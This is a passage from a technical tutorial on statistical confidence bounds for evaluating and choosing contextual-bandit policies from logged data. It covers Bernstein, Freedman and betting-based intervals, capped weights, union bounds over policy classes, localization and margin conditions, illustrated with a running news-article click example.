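$$\mathrm{Var}\big[d\,(r-\hat r)\big]\le\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\frac{(\pi_c-\hat\pi)^2(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\Big(\sigma^2(x,a)+\big(r^*-\hat r\big)^2(x,a)\Big)\Big].$$

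Squaring the difference weight puts $\mu^2$ in the denominator, and averaging over the logged action cancels one factor of $\mu$. The mean squared residual for an action is the reward's variance $\sigma^2$ plus the square of the model's error. The inequality omits only the square of the product's mean, which is at most $0.05^2=0.0025$ here.

When two deterministic policies disagree, $(\pi_c-\hat\pi)^2$ equals 1 at each of their two actions and zero elsewhere. In the running example the right-hand side is therefore $0.05\times2\times\tfrac{1}{0.1}\times0.09=0.09$. (It equals the mean squared residual only because the mean squared weight happens to be 1.)

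The variance is proportional to the fraction of contexts on which the policies disagree. A smaller change of policy therefore has a smaller margin, but that margin is a larger share of the largest possible regret. If the policies disagreed on 0.5 percent of contexts instead of 5 percent, the margin would fall from 0.0031 to 0.0012, and the largest possible regret would fall from 0.05 to 0.005. The margin would then be almost a quarter of the largest possible regret, up from about 6 percent.

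Rare actions increase both terms. If the logging policy had taken the two policies' actions with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the weights would be 100, the variance 0.9, and the margin 0.012.

A better reward model reduces the margin by shrinking the residuals, but only up to a point. Suppose every action succeeds 90 percent of the time. With $\hat r=0$, the residual is the reward itself, its mean square is 0.9, and the margin is 0.0092. A model that is off by ten percentage points everywhere reduces the mean square to 0.10 and the margin to 0.0033. A perfect model reduces the margin only to 0.0031, because the reward is still noisy. Reducing the noise's contribution to the margin requires more records, higher logging probabilities or policies that disagree less. If the reward had no noise, a perfect model would leave only the range term of 0.0003.

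### The context term

Hoeffding's inequality also gave the margin of 0.0094 for the predicted gap. If that margin is kept, it makes up three quarters of the total margin of 0.0125. An analyst would then get a smaller margin, 0.0084, without any reward model. Setting $\hat r=0$ makes the predicted gap zero in every context, so it needs no margin and the whole failure probability goes to the estimated error.

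Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound by using the variance of the predicted gap $g(x)$. The gap is zero where the policies agree and at most 1 in size on the 5 percent of contexts where they disagree, so its variance is at most 0.05. With a range of 2, the context term falls from 0.0094 to 0.0021, and the total falls to 0.0052. This calculation assumes that 5 percent is the population disagreement rate. If the analyst only measured the rate on the log, it is an estimate.

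The single sum from the previous section gives an even tighter bound. Each $Z_i$ has variance at most 0.14, and because only one bound is needed, it can use the whole failure probability of 0.05. The resulting margin of error is 0.0035. If $\hat\pi$ takes the action with the highest predicted reward in every context, the analyst can drop the predicted gap and needs only a one-sided bound, so the regret is at most $\hat e+0.0025$.

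### When the logging policy changed over time

So far we have assumed that the records are independent, but many systems learn while they run. If a news page shows an article more often after it attracts clicks, the logging probability at visit 500 depends on the clicks at the first 499 visits. The difference weight also depends on those clicks, so the products are no longer independent.

The earlier records determine $\mu_i$, the logging policy at record $i$. Given those records, the expected product is still the true error of the predicted gap, because $\mu_i$ cancels just as $\mu$ did. This holds whatever the earlier records are, provided that $\hat r$ and the two policies being compared were fixed before the first record and that earlier actions do not affect later contexts and rewards.

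Subtracting the true error from each product leaves a quantity $X_i$ whose expected value, given everything before it, is zero. Such quantities are called martingale differences, and their running sum is a martingale. A standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the gambler may change the stakes after seeing earlier results but the expected gain from the next round is still zero.

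Freedman's inequality, from 1975, extends Bernstein's to this case. Suppose that no $X_i$ exceeds $b$, and that the variances of the $X_i$, each taken given the earlier records, add up to at most $nV$ for some $V$ fixed in advance. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nX_i\le\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{b\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

Voráček and Orabona (2025) point out in *STaR-Bets* that the usual statement has an extra factor of 2 in this last term, which a later proof for independent variables also removes.

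The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality also covers martingale differences, but it uses the size of the largest step. According to *A gentle introduction to the differential equation method and dynamic concentration* (2020), Freedman's inequality roughly replaces the square of that size with the one-step variance, which is a great advantage when large steps are rare. In the running example, the one-step variance is 0.09 and the squared largest step is about 100.

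The proof is short. Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, give a version that starts from the fact that $e^z\le1+z+(e-2)z^2$ whenever $z\le1$. Take $z=\lambda X_i$ for some fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/b$, and average given the earlier records, writing $\mathbb{E}_i$ for that average. The term $\lambda X_i$ averages to zero, and since $1+y\le e^y$,

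$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[e^{\lambda X_i}\big]\le\exp\!\big((e-2)\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}_i[X_i^2]\big).$$

The range limits how large $\lambda$ can be, and the conditional variance controls the exponent. Dividing each $e^{\lambda X_i}$ by its bound gives a factor whose conditional mean is at most 1. The product of all $n$ factors,

$$M_n=\exp\!\Big(\lambda\sum_iX_i-(e-2)\lambda^2\sum_i\mathbb{E}_i[X_i^2]\Big),$$

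therefore also has a mean of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with such a mean reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_iX_i\le(e-2)\lambda\sum_i\mathbb{E}_i[X_i^2]+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

The best $\lambda$ makes the two terms equal, which gives $2\sqrt{(e-2)\,nV\ln(1/\delta)}$. The constant $2\sqrt{e-2}$ is about 1.69, compared with $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ in Freedman's inequality. The latter is smaller because Freedman's proof, which *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) reproduces, has $e^\lambda-1-\lambda$ in place of $(e-2)\lambda^2$ when $b=1$, and this is close to $\lambda^2/2$ for small $\lambda$.

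The analyst has to choose $\lambda$ before seeing the data, and the best choice depends on the variance. A poor guess of the variance widens the bound only a little. In the theorem of Beygelzimer and colleagues, guessing half the true summed variance widens it by 6 percent, and guessing a quarter widens it by 25 percent.

When the logging system learns as it runs, a bound on the variance usually comes from a floor on the logging probabilities. Suppose the page in the running example adapts but always gives each article a probability of at least 0.05. Then the variance is at most 0.18, the range is at most 40, and the margin is 0.0046. Some learning rules have no floor. As *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* explains, a rule that always takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound is deterministic given the past, so the other actions have probability zero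 and the weights can be infinite. Thompson sampling, which randomizes according to how likely each action is to be the best, works with the method if someone can compute its probabilities.

### A published bound for the value of one policy

Theorem 3.9 of Dudík and colleagues applies Freedman's inequality to the doubly robust estimate of one policy's value. It covers logging policies that change over time and allows for errors in the logging probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

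$$\big|\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)-V(\pi)\big|\le\delta_\varrho\delta_\Delta+2\max\left\{\frac{(1+M)\ln(2/\delta)}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{\big(\mathrm{Var}_x[r^*(x,\pi)]+2\delta_\varrho\delta_\Delta+M\varrho_{\max}e_{\hat r}\big)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right\}.$$

The symbols stand for limits that the analyst has to supply:

- $\delta_\Delta$ limits the reward model's average absolute error at the actions $\pi$ takes, and $e_{\hat r}$ limits the mean squared residual there.
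- $M$ limits the estimated importance weight $\pi/\hat\mu$.
- $\varrho_{\max}$ limits the ratio $\varrho=\mu/\hat\mu$ of true to estimated logging probability, and $\delta_\varrho$ limits its distance from 1.

The last quantity, $\mathrm{Var}_x[r^*(x,\pi)]$, is the variance between contexts of the policy's true mean reward.

The product $\delta_\varrho\delta_\Delta$ bounds the bias and is the only part that does not shrink as the log grows. Under the square root, $M\varrho_{\max}e_{\hat r}$ accounts for the variance due to importance weighting. Because $e_{\hat r}$ includes the reward noise, this term remains even with a perfect reward model. The term with $1+M$ comes from the range of a single record's contribution and matters mainly in short logs.

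The theorem also covers the case where an analyst deliberately overstates the logging probabilities to reduce the weights. Doubling the recorded probabilities halves both $M$ and $\varrho_{\max}$, so the part of the variance bound due to weighting falls by a factor of four. It also introduces a bias of up to $0.5\,\delta_\Delta$, which is acceptable if the reward model is good.

When the probabilities are recorded, $\delta_\varrho=0$ and $\varrho_{\max}=1$. In the running example, each policy has $M=10$ and $e_{\hat r}=0.09$. If the mean reward is the same in every context and each policy gets half the failure probability, the bound for one policy is 0.0126. Adding the bounds for the two policies gives a regret bound of 0.025, which is half the largest possible regret. Applying the same proof to the difference, written as a single sum of the $Z_i$, gives 0.0045. This exceeds the 0.0035 above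 because the theorem has the constant 2 where the sharper inequality has $\sqrt2$.

Dudík and colleagues expect the bound to be too loose to use as a confidence interval in most settings, and offer it mainly to show how the two kinds of error combine. They add that internet logs are often large enough for the bound to come close to its limit, $\delta_\varrho\delta_\Delta$.

### Unknown variance

To use any of these bounds in practice, we need a value for the variance, which depends on the unknown $r^*$. The cautious choice is the mean squared weight, which is an upper bound on the variance because a squared residual is at most 1. In the running example, the mean squared weight is 1, and using it raises the margin from 0.0031 to 0.0097.

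An empirical Bernstein inequality uses the variance measured on the log instead. Maurer and Pontil prove that, for independent variables with a range of $c$ and sample variance $\hat v$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[X]-\bar X\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat v\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The paper's version has $c=1$, and applying it to weighted residuals without restoring the range $c$ would make the last term twenty times too small in the running example. The constants come from a second use of the union bound. Half of the failure probability covers Bennett's inequality, and the other half covers the statement that the true standard deviation exceeds the measured one by at most $c\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/(n-1)}$. Substituting the larger standard deviation raises the last term's coefficient by 2, from $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac73$.

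Covering both directions turns $\ln(2/\delta)$ into $\ln(4/\delta)$. If the measured variance is 0.09, the margin for the estimated error is then 0.0054, against 0.0031 with a known variance. Nearly all the increase comes from the range term, which is now 0.0024. It fades as the log grows, and with a million records the empirical margin would be only about 30 percent wider than the one with a known variance. (The measured variance can also serve as a penalty when choosing between policies.)

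### Heavy-tailed weights

The range term is a much worse problem when weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, an early study of this problem, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) aimed to prove that a new policy is good enough before anyone runs it. One of their tests used 100,000 simulated runs of mountain car, a standard control problem, with up to 20 decisions per run. They rescaled each run's total reward to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplied it by the weights of all the run's decisions. The largest possible weighted reward was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316.

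The average weighted reward was 0.191. The researchers compared four lower bounds on the policy's true value, each with 95 percent confidence:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the whole observed distribution) | 0.055 |
| Capped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein lower bounds are useless here because they fall below zero, and the policy's value cannot be negative. Thomas and colleagues introduced the capped method, which replaces every weighted reward above a threshold with the threshold. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the policy's value. It also reduces the range from a billion to the threshold. A low threshold discards real reward, while a high one loosens the bound by increasing the term that depends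 on the range. The best threshold in this test was around 100. The threshold must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues chose it with a twentieth of the runs and computed the bound on the rest.

The method was also tested on a simulator of advertising decisions, built from the records of a large company's website. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 decisions, and the new policy's true value was about 0.086. With two million simulated visitors, the method gave a lower bound of 0.077 for the new policy, just above the existing policy's value. With five million, the bound rose to 0.0803. The lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality never exceeded −22.

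Capping works in one direction only, and this limits its use for regret. Products of difference weight and residual can be large and positive or large and negative. Raising the very negative ones to a floor can only increase the average, so an upper bound on regret stays valid, but lowering the very positive ones would break it. The large positive products disappear when $\pi_c$ is the logging policy itself and the analyst uses no reward model. The product is then $(1-\hat\pi/\mu)\,r$, which never exceeds 1, so a floor under the negative products is enough to limit the range. This covers the common case of comparing a new policy with the one already running. (Weights with no upper limit need further tools.)

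### Intervals from betting

A newer family of methods reduces the cost of not knowing the variance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe a separate game for every candidate value $m$ of the unknown mean. The statistician starts each game with one unit of money and bets on whether the next observation will be above or below $m$. After observation $X_i$, the wealth becomes

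$$W_i=W_{i-1}\big(1+\ell_i\,(X_i-m)\big),$$

where the stake $\ell_i$ may depend on earlier observations but not on $X_i$. If $m$ is the true mean, the game is fair and the wealth reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The confidence interval consists of the values of $m$ at which the statistician has not reached $1/\delta$.

This generalizes the proof of Freedman's inequality, where $M_n$ corresponds to the wealth and $\lambda$ to the stake. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are also special cases, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023). They are wider than necessary partly because the mean of $M_n$ is usually below 1, which corresponds to a game slightly unfair to the statistician. The betting method instead uses a game that is exactly fair at the true mean, and its stakes can adapt to the variance seen so far.

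Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give a simpler version with an explicit formula. For observations rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a constant stake $\lambda$, the interval extends on either side of the average by

$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)+\big(-\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda\big)\sum_i(X_i-\hat m_{i-1})^2}{n\lambda},$$

where $\hat m_{i-1}$ is an estimate of the mean from the earlier observations only. The measured variance enters directly, so there is no need for a separate statement about it. As $n$ grows, with stakes that adapt to the data, the width approaches that of Bernstein's interval with a known variance. The interval of Maurer and Pontil stays about 9 percent wider at 95 percent confidence, however long the log.

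In the running example, $\lambda=0.4$ gives a margin of 0.0034 for the estimated error, and $\lambda=0.08$ gives 0.0022 for the context term. In the table, we assume measured variances of 0.09 and 0.05, and each margin covers both directions with $\delta=0.025$.

| Inequality | Context term | Estimated error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0094 | 0.094 | 0.103 |
| Bernstein, variance known | 0.0021 | 0.0031 | 0.0052 |
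| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0025 | 0.0054 | 0.0079 |
| Betting, explicit formula | 0.0022 | 0.0034 | 0.0056 |

The formula also works if the logging policy changed over time, because it requires only that each observation have the same mean given the earlier ones and that the observations' range have a known limit.

Voráček and Orabona improve the stakes for a log of fixed length. In the game behind Hoeffding's inequality, the statistician's wealth may reach $1/\delta$ partway through and then fall back below it. Their method stops betting once wealth reaches this target. Until then, it recalculates each stake from the number of rounds left and the amount still to win. They prove that applying this to Hoeffding's stakes never widens the interval. They also prove that their own algorithm, without the recalculation, gives an interval whose width is optimal up to a factor that tends to 1. In tests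 with Beta and Bernoulli variables, the full method gave shorter intervals than both empirical Bernstein and the earlier betting method. How much the recalculation helps in theory is an open question. Its benefit may also be different for weighted residuals, since nearly all of them take a single value.

The first three rows of the table are valid only if the analyst fixed the log's length beforehand. An operator who keeps collecting records until the result looks convincing needs a confidence sequence. The explicit betting formula already gives one, but with a constant stake its margin levels off above zero as the log grows. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* builds confidence sequences for policy values from betting and doubly robust terms, with widths that depend on the measured variance instead of the largest weight. In its example, a trial assigns a new treatment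 to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Nearly all the weights for that treatment are 5, but a bound based on the range would have to allow for 1000.

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses the same sequences to discard policies while the data are still arriving. Monitoring widens the bound because it replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(1.65/\delta)+2\ln(\ln S+1)$, where $S$ is the summed variance so far. With $\delta=0.05$ and $S=10{,}000$, the main term is about 70 percent wider than Bernstein's for a log of fixed length.

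## Policies chosen with the held-out data: restricting the comparison to nearby policies

The margins derived so far hold for one chosen policy and one comparison policy, both fixed before anyone looked at the held-out rewards, however many candidates the training process tried on other data. A bound over many policies becomes necessary once held-out errors influence the choice. This happens when an analyst estimates the regret of 1,000 candidates and deploys the one with the lowest estimate, or tests one policy, dislikes the result and tries another. Comparing $\hat\pi$ with the best policy in a class also requires such a bound. The best policy is fixed, so Bernstein's inequality applies to it, but the analyst doesn't know which policy it is, so a computable bound has to hold for every candidate.

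Ordinary confidence intervals can fail badly when the same records are used to choose a policy and evaluate it. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated a two-action experiment in which both actions work equally well in 30 percent of contexts, so many policies are equally good. They used the same records to pick the best small decision tree and to compute a 95 percent interval for its advantage over random choice. The interval contained the true value only 51 to 66 percent of the time, and larger samples did not help. In a simulation built from 14,116 people's ratings of jokes, coverage was between 2 and 10 percent, and the estimates averaged between 2.46 and 3.73, above the true value of 2.197.

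### Counting the policies

For a finite class of $M$ policies, the union bound extends Bernstein's inequality to all of them. Each policy $\pi$ has its own predicted gap, with variance $v_g(\pi)$, and its own product of difference weight and residual, with variance $v_e(\pi)$. In the running example these two quantities have ranges of 2 and 20. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated regret of every policy in the class is within

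$$\sqrt{\frac{2v_g(\pi)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2v_e(\pi)L}{n}}+\frac{20L}{3n},\qquad L=\ln\frac{4M}{\delta},$$

of its true regret. Since the statement covers every policy, it also covers whichever one the analyst picks, for whatever reason.

With $\delta=0.05$, $L$ is 4.4 for one policy and 11.3 for 1,000 policies. If a policy may disagree with $\pi_c$ in every context, $v_g$ can be as large as 1 and $v_e$ as large as $2\times10\times0.09=1.8$. The margin is then 0.036 for 1,000 policies, about 60 percent wider than the margin of 0.022 for a single policy that disagrees everywhere.

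A union bound over every policy fails when the class is infinite. For example, a tree that splits visitors by age can put the split anywhere, so there are infinitely many such trees, although most of them differ from a similar tree on very few visitors. A cover is a finite list of policies such that every policy in the class disagrees with some policy on the list on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of contexts. The union bound is then applied to this list.

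The size of the list depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the policy class. For policies with two actions, this is the largest number of contexts to which the class can assign actions in every possible combination. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) includes a lemma that a class of VC dimension $d$ has a cover of at most $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ policies, so $d\ln(41/\varepsilon)$ replaces $\ln M$. According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), linear rules on $k$ features have dimension $k+1$. Trees of depth $\ell$ have dimension of order at most $2^\ell\log k$, and neural networks with $\ell$ layers, $p$ parameters and piecewise linear activations have dimension of order at most $\ell p\log p$.

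Suppose that a linear rule on five features decides, for each visitor, whether to keep the comparison policy's article or switch to the reward model's favourite. The VC dimension is 6. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $L$ rises to 68 and the margin to 0.091. A complete proof needs a further allowance for the logged records on which a policy and its stand-in from the cover disagree, because a weight of 10 can make even a few of them matter. For a network with a million parameters, the same calculation gives a margin far above 1. (With more than two actions, the Natarajan dimension takes over the role of the VC dimension.)

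### Shrinking the neighbourhood

Most of the 0.036 comes from policies that differ greatly from $\pi_c$. An operator who would deploy only a modest change does not need a bound for those policies. Localization means proving the bound only for policies that disagree with the comparison policy by at most some $\rho$.

For deterministic policies, both variances are proportional to the disagreement, as before. In the running example, $v_g$ is at most $\rho$ and $v_e$ at most $1.8\rho$. Substituting these into the bound for 1,000 policies gives a margin of about

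$$0.0352\sqrt\rho+0.0008 .$$

| Largest disagreement $\rho$ | Margin for 1,000 policies | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.036 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.0087 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.0043 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.0019 | 0.001 |

Restricting the class to policies within 5 percent disagreement reduces the margin from 0.036 to 0.0087. If the restriction also shortens the list from 1,000 policies to 50, the margin falls to 0.0074.

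The gain looks smaller per affected visitor. To prove that a policy within the 5 percent neighbourhood beats $\pi_c$, its estimated advantage has to exceed 0.0087, which is 17 percentage points on the visits where the two disagree. A policy that changes every decision needs an average advantage of only 3.6 points. Localization therefore helps when the improvement is concentrated in few contexts. When the two policies disagree on less than about 0.3 percent of visits, the margin exceeds the largest possible regret, so the records give no tighter bound than the disagreement rate alone.

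Disagreement depends only on contexts, so an analyst can measure it almost exactly on a large set of past visits without needing their rewards. The analyst can then drop policies that exceed 5 percent before using the held-out log. Alternatively, the analyst can use the reward model to switch only the 5 percent of visitors with the largest predicted advantage, which keeps every candidate within the neighbourhood.

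### Covering every radius

We often don't know beforehand how far the best candidate will be from $\pi_c$. We don't need to know this for a finite class, because each policy has one fixed disagreement and Bernstein's inequality uses that policy's own variance. A single union bound over the 1,000 policies then gives the margin $0.0352\sqrt\rho+0.0008$ at every radius simultaneously.

In an infinite class, the usual proof bounds the largest error over a whole group of policies, so a distant policy in the group can widen the margin for the near ones. Peeling avoids this by dividing the class into shells. The outermost shell holds policies with disagreement between 1/2 and 1, the next holds those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. Nine shells reach down to 1/512, and one more holds all the closer policies. Each shell has its own bound, which uses the largest disagreement in that shell and one tenth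 of the total failure probability. All ten bounds then hold together, and the analyst uses the one for the chosen policy's shell.

Peeling widens the margin only slightly. Dividing the failure probability by ten adds 2.3 to $L$, and rounding $\rho$ up to the edge of its shell increases the main terms by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$. For the linear rule on five features, fixing a 5 percent neighbourhood in advance gives a margin of 0.024, before the allowance for imperfect covering. With shells, a policy at 5 percent falls in the shell ending at 6.25 percent, and the margin is 0.027. Localized bounds of this type also apply to other decisions, such as setting an auction's reserve price.

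### Neighbourhoods picked with the held-out data

The smaller margin is not justified if the analyst uses the held-out rewards to pick the neighbourhood and then treats it as fixed. The shells account for one form of this, in which the analyst tries several radii and reports the most favourable. Using the held-out rewards to choose the centre requires a larger correction. If the analyst finds the policy with the highest estimate and then compares it with its neighbours, both policies in each pair depend on those rewards. The union bound then has to cover all 499,500 pairs that 1,000 policies can form, which raises $L$ to 17.5 and the margin at 5 percent disagreement from 0.0087 to 0.011.

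Alternatively, the analyst can split the log, choose a policy with half of the records, and test it against $\pi_c$ on the other half, where it counts as fixed in advance. In the running example, the test on 50,000 records has a margin of 0.0076 at 5 percent disagreement, smaller than the 0.0087 from using all 100,000 records with a union bound over 1,000 policies. With fewer than 80 policies, the union bound gives the smaller margin. However, the chosen policy may be worse because the choice uses only half of the rewards, and the test doesn't compare it with the unknown best policy of the class.

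Whitehouse and colleagues waste fewer records by repeatedly refitting the policy on all earlier records and testing it on the next batch, so they never test a policy on records used to choose it. In their two-action simulation, coverage was close to 95 percent when the logging probabilities fell slowly or not at all. Their interval was narrower than those from splitting the log in half.

### Faster rates from a margin condition

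Without further assumptions, the bound on regret relative to the best policy in a class shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of records $n$, so halving it takes four times as many records. Localization, which restricts the comparison to policies near the best one, can improve on this rate if a policy with low regret must agree with the best one almost everywhere. The variance of the estimated difference in value between the two policies then shrinks as the choice improves, which tightens the bound further.

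The margin condition supplies the missing link. Let the lead in a context be the true mean reward of the best action minus that of the second best. The condition requires, for some constants $C$ and $\alpha>0$,

$$\Pr(\text{lead}\le t)\le C\,t^\alpha\qquad\text{for every } t\ge0 .$$

The margin condition limits how many contexts are near-ties. If leads are spread evenly between 0 and 10 percentage points, a tenth of contexts have a lead below one point and a twentieth have a lead below half a point, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$. A larger $\alpha$ means near-ties are rarer. The extreme case is a hard margin, where every context has a lead of at least some $h>0$. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, traces the condition to work on classification by Mammen and Tsybakov in 1999 and credits Kitagawa and Tetenov with bringing it to policy learning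 in 2018.

Suppose also that the class contains the policy $\pi^*$ that takes the best action in every context. Take any policy that disagrees with $\pi^*$ on a fraction $\rho$ of contexts. It loses at least $t$ wherever it disagrees and the lead exceeds $t$, so

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\ge t\,\big(\rho-C\,t^\alpha\big).$$

Choosing $t$ so that $C\,t^\alpha=\rho/2$ makes the right-hand side a constant times $\rho^{(1+\alpha)/\alpha}$. Rearranging the inequality shows that disagreement is at most a constant times $\text{regret}^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$.

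Now let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest doubly robust estimate. Its estimated regret relative to $\pi^*$ is at most zero, so its true regret $R$ is no larger than the localized margin around $\pi^*$. (Nobody needs to know $\pi^*$ for this step. It is a fixed policy, so the union bound covers $M$ pairs and not all of them.) Write $d$ for the complexity of the class, meaning $\ln M$ or the VC dimension times a logarithm of $n$. Up to constants and terms of order $d/n$,

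$$R\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\rho\,d}{n}}\;\lesssim\;R^{\frac{\alpha}{2(1+\alpha)}}\Big(\frac dn\Big)^{1/2},$$

and solving for $R$ gives

$$R\;\lesssim\;\Big(\frac dn\Big)^{\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}} .$$

The exponent is close to $1/2$ when $\alpha$ is near zero, equals $2/3$ when $\alpha=1$, and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. Halving the regret therefore takes about four times as many records when $\alpha$ is near zero, about 2.8 times as many when $\alpha=1$, and close to twice as many when $\alpha$ is large.

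Whether this helps for a given log depends on the constants. In the running example with 1,000 policies that may disagree everywhere, the single sum of the $Z_i$, whose variance is at most $2.8\rho$, gives a regret bound of 0.024 at 100,000 records without a margin condition. If every context has a lead of at least 10 percentage points, disagreement is at most ten times the regret, and the bound falls to 0.0068. With a million records, the bound is 0.0075 without the condition and 0.00068 with it. But a lead of one percentage point gives 0.057 at 100,000 records, which is worse than the bound without the condition. Click rates often differ by less than a point, so a news page may need a very long log before the faster rate helps.

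An analyst also cannot report the improved figure as a certificate without knowing $C$ and $\alpha$, which both depend on the unknown $r^*$. The margin condition explains how quickly regret should fall. By contrast, the localized margin around a known $\pi_c$ uses only the disagreement and a bound on the residuals.

### When the condition fails

The argument fails when actions have exactly equal expected reward. If a drug has no effect on a third of patients, two policies can treat that third differently and have the same value, so low regret does not imply low disagreement. The ten articles with equal click rates are an extreme case, since every policy has zero regret in that example.

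A subtler failure occurs when the class does not contain the best rule. Suppose half of visitors prefer article A by ten percentage points, the other half prefer article B by ten points, and the class contains only "always A" and "always B". Every visitor has a clear preference, yet the two policies have equal value and disagree on everyone. If the split is slightly uneven, finding the better policy is as slow as it would be without any margin.

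Luedtke and Chambaz (2017), in *Faster Rates for Policy Learning*, use a version of the condition that permits exact ties, because it counts only contexts with a lead above zero. It suits a policy that follows a reward model. With two actions, let $\epsilon$ be the model's largest error in predicting the difference between their mean rewards. The policy chooses wrongly only where the true difference is at most $\epsilon$, and it loses at most $\epsilon$ there. Its regret is therefore at most

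$$\epsilon\cdot\Pr(0<\text{lead}\le\epsilon)\le C\,\epsilon^{1+\alpha}.$$

If leads are spread evenly up to 20 percentage points and the model is never off by more than two points, then it can err on at most a tenth of contexts, and the regret is at most 0.002. Ties add no regret. However, a log usually provides far too little information to bound the largest error in any context. If the bound uses the root mean squared error instead, the exponent on the error drops from $1+\alpha$ to $2(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)$, or from 2 to $4/3$ when $\alpha=1$. This result assumes that the class contains every possible policy.

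### Slightly faster than $1/\sqrt n$ without a margin

Luedtke and Chambaz also prove, without a margin condition, that the regret of the policy with the highest estimated value falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The result assumes two actions, independent records, a policy class of limited complexity and sufficiently accurate value estimates. The class need not contain the best policy overall, and several policies may tie for best.

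This does not contradict the proofs that $1/\sqrt n$ is the best possible rate. Those proofs allow an adversary to pick a new distribution for each $n$, with more and more contexts in which the best actions have nearly equal value. Luedtke and Chambaz's result fixes the distribution first and then lets $n$ grow. For any fixed distribution, the chosen policy eventually comes close to some best policy, the variance of the difference tends to zero, and the regret falls below any constant multiple of $1/\sqrt n$. But the $n$ required may be larger than the size of any log the analyst will ever have, so the theorem gives no numerical bound on the regret for a particular $n$.

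Whitehouse and colleagues extend this to experiments whose logging probabilities shrink over time. They assume that the smallest probability at round $t$ is of order $t^{-a}$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1. Importance weights then become more variable as the experiment goes on, and the best regret rate that holds for every distribution is $n^{-(1-a)/2}$. Their method gives later records less weight and then maximizes the importance-weighted value. They prove that, for each fixed distribution, the chosen policy's expected regret falls faster than this rate, without assuming a margin condition or a unique best policy. The collection of sets on which two policies in the class disagree must have finite VC dimension.

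Their proof uses localization twice. A bound over the whole class shows that regret tends to zero, so the chosen policy approaches the set of best policies, though it may keep moving between them. They then apply a bound restricted to pairs of policies at a small distance $s$, where distance is the square root of disagreement. The main term of that bound is proportional to $s\sqrt{\ln(A/s)}$ for some constant $A$, so it vanishes relative to the general rate as $s$ shrinks. They note that the theorem gives no rate for this, and suspect that one could construct cases where it is arbitrarily slow. In their simulations, regret divided by the general rate fell towards zero, but more slowly for $a=0.5$. At that setting, their interval's coverage in the two-action simulation was only about 77 to 82 percent.

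### A hard margin without the best rule

In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) keep the hard margin but drop the requirement that the best rule belong to the class. They study two actions and use policies that may abstain. An abstention earns the average of the two actions' rewards plus a small bonus $b$.

The algorithm finds the policy with the highest importance-weighted value on the first half of the records. It then collects all policies whose estimated value is close to the highest, with a tolerance that shrinks when two policies' estimates come from nearly the same terms, as in a localized bound. It modifies each policy in this set to abstain wherever it disagrees with the leading policy. Because the first half of the records determined the set, the algorithm uses the second half to pick the best of these abstaining policies.

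Let $\kappa$ be the smallest probability with which the logging policy takes either action. With known logging probabilities and a class of VC dimension $d$, the regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\frac{d\ln(n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{b\,\kappa^2\,n}.$$

The bonus for abstaining serves the same purpose as a margin between the two actions' values. When the actions are nearly equal, abstaining gives a higher reward than either, so near-ties no longer slow learning. If the learner doesn't actually receive the bonus and each abstention is replaced by a coin toss between the two actions, the guarantee returns to the usual order of $1/\sqrt n$.

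Sawarni and colleagues get a policy that never abstains by setting $b=h/2$ and using a third split of the log to choose actions in the contexts where the first policy abstained. Under a hard margin $h$, the final regret is at most of order $(D+d\ln(n/d)+\ln(1/\delta))/(\kappa^2hn)$, where $D$ is the largest number of distinct contexts on which any two policies in the class disagree. If a web page distinguishes 100 kinds of visitor, $D$ is at most 100. If age is a continuous feature, $D$ is usually infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

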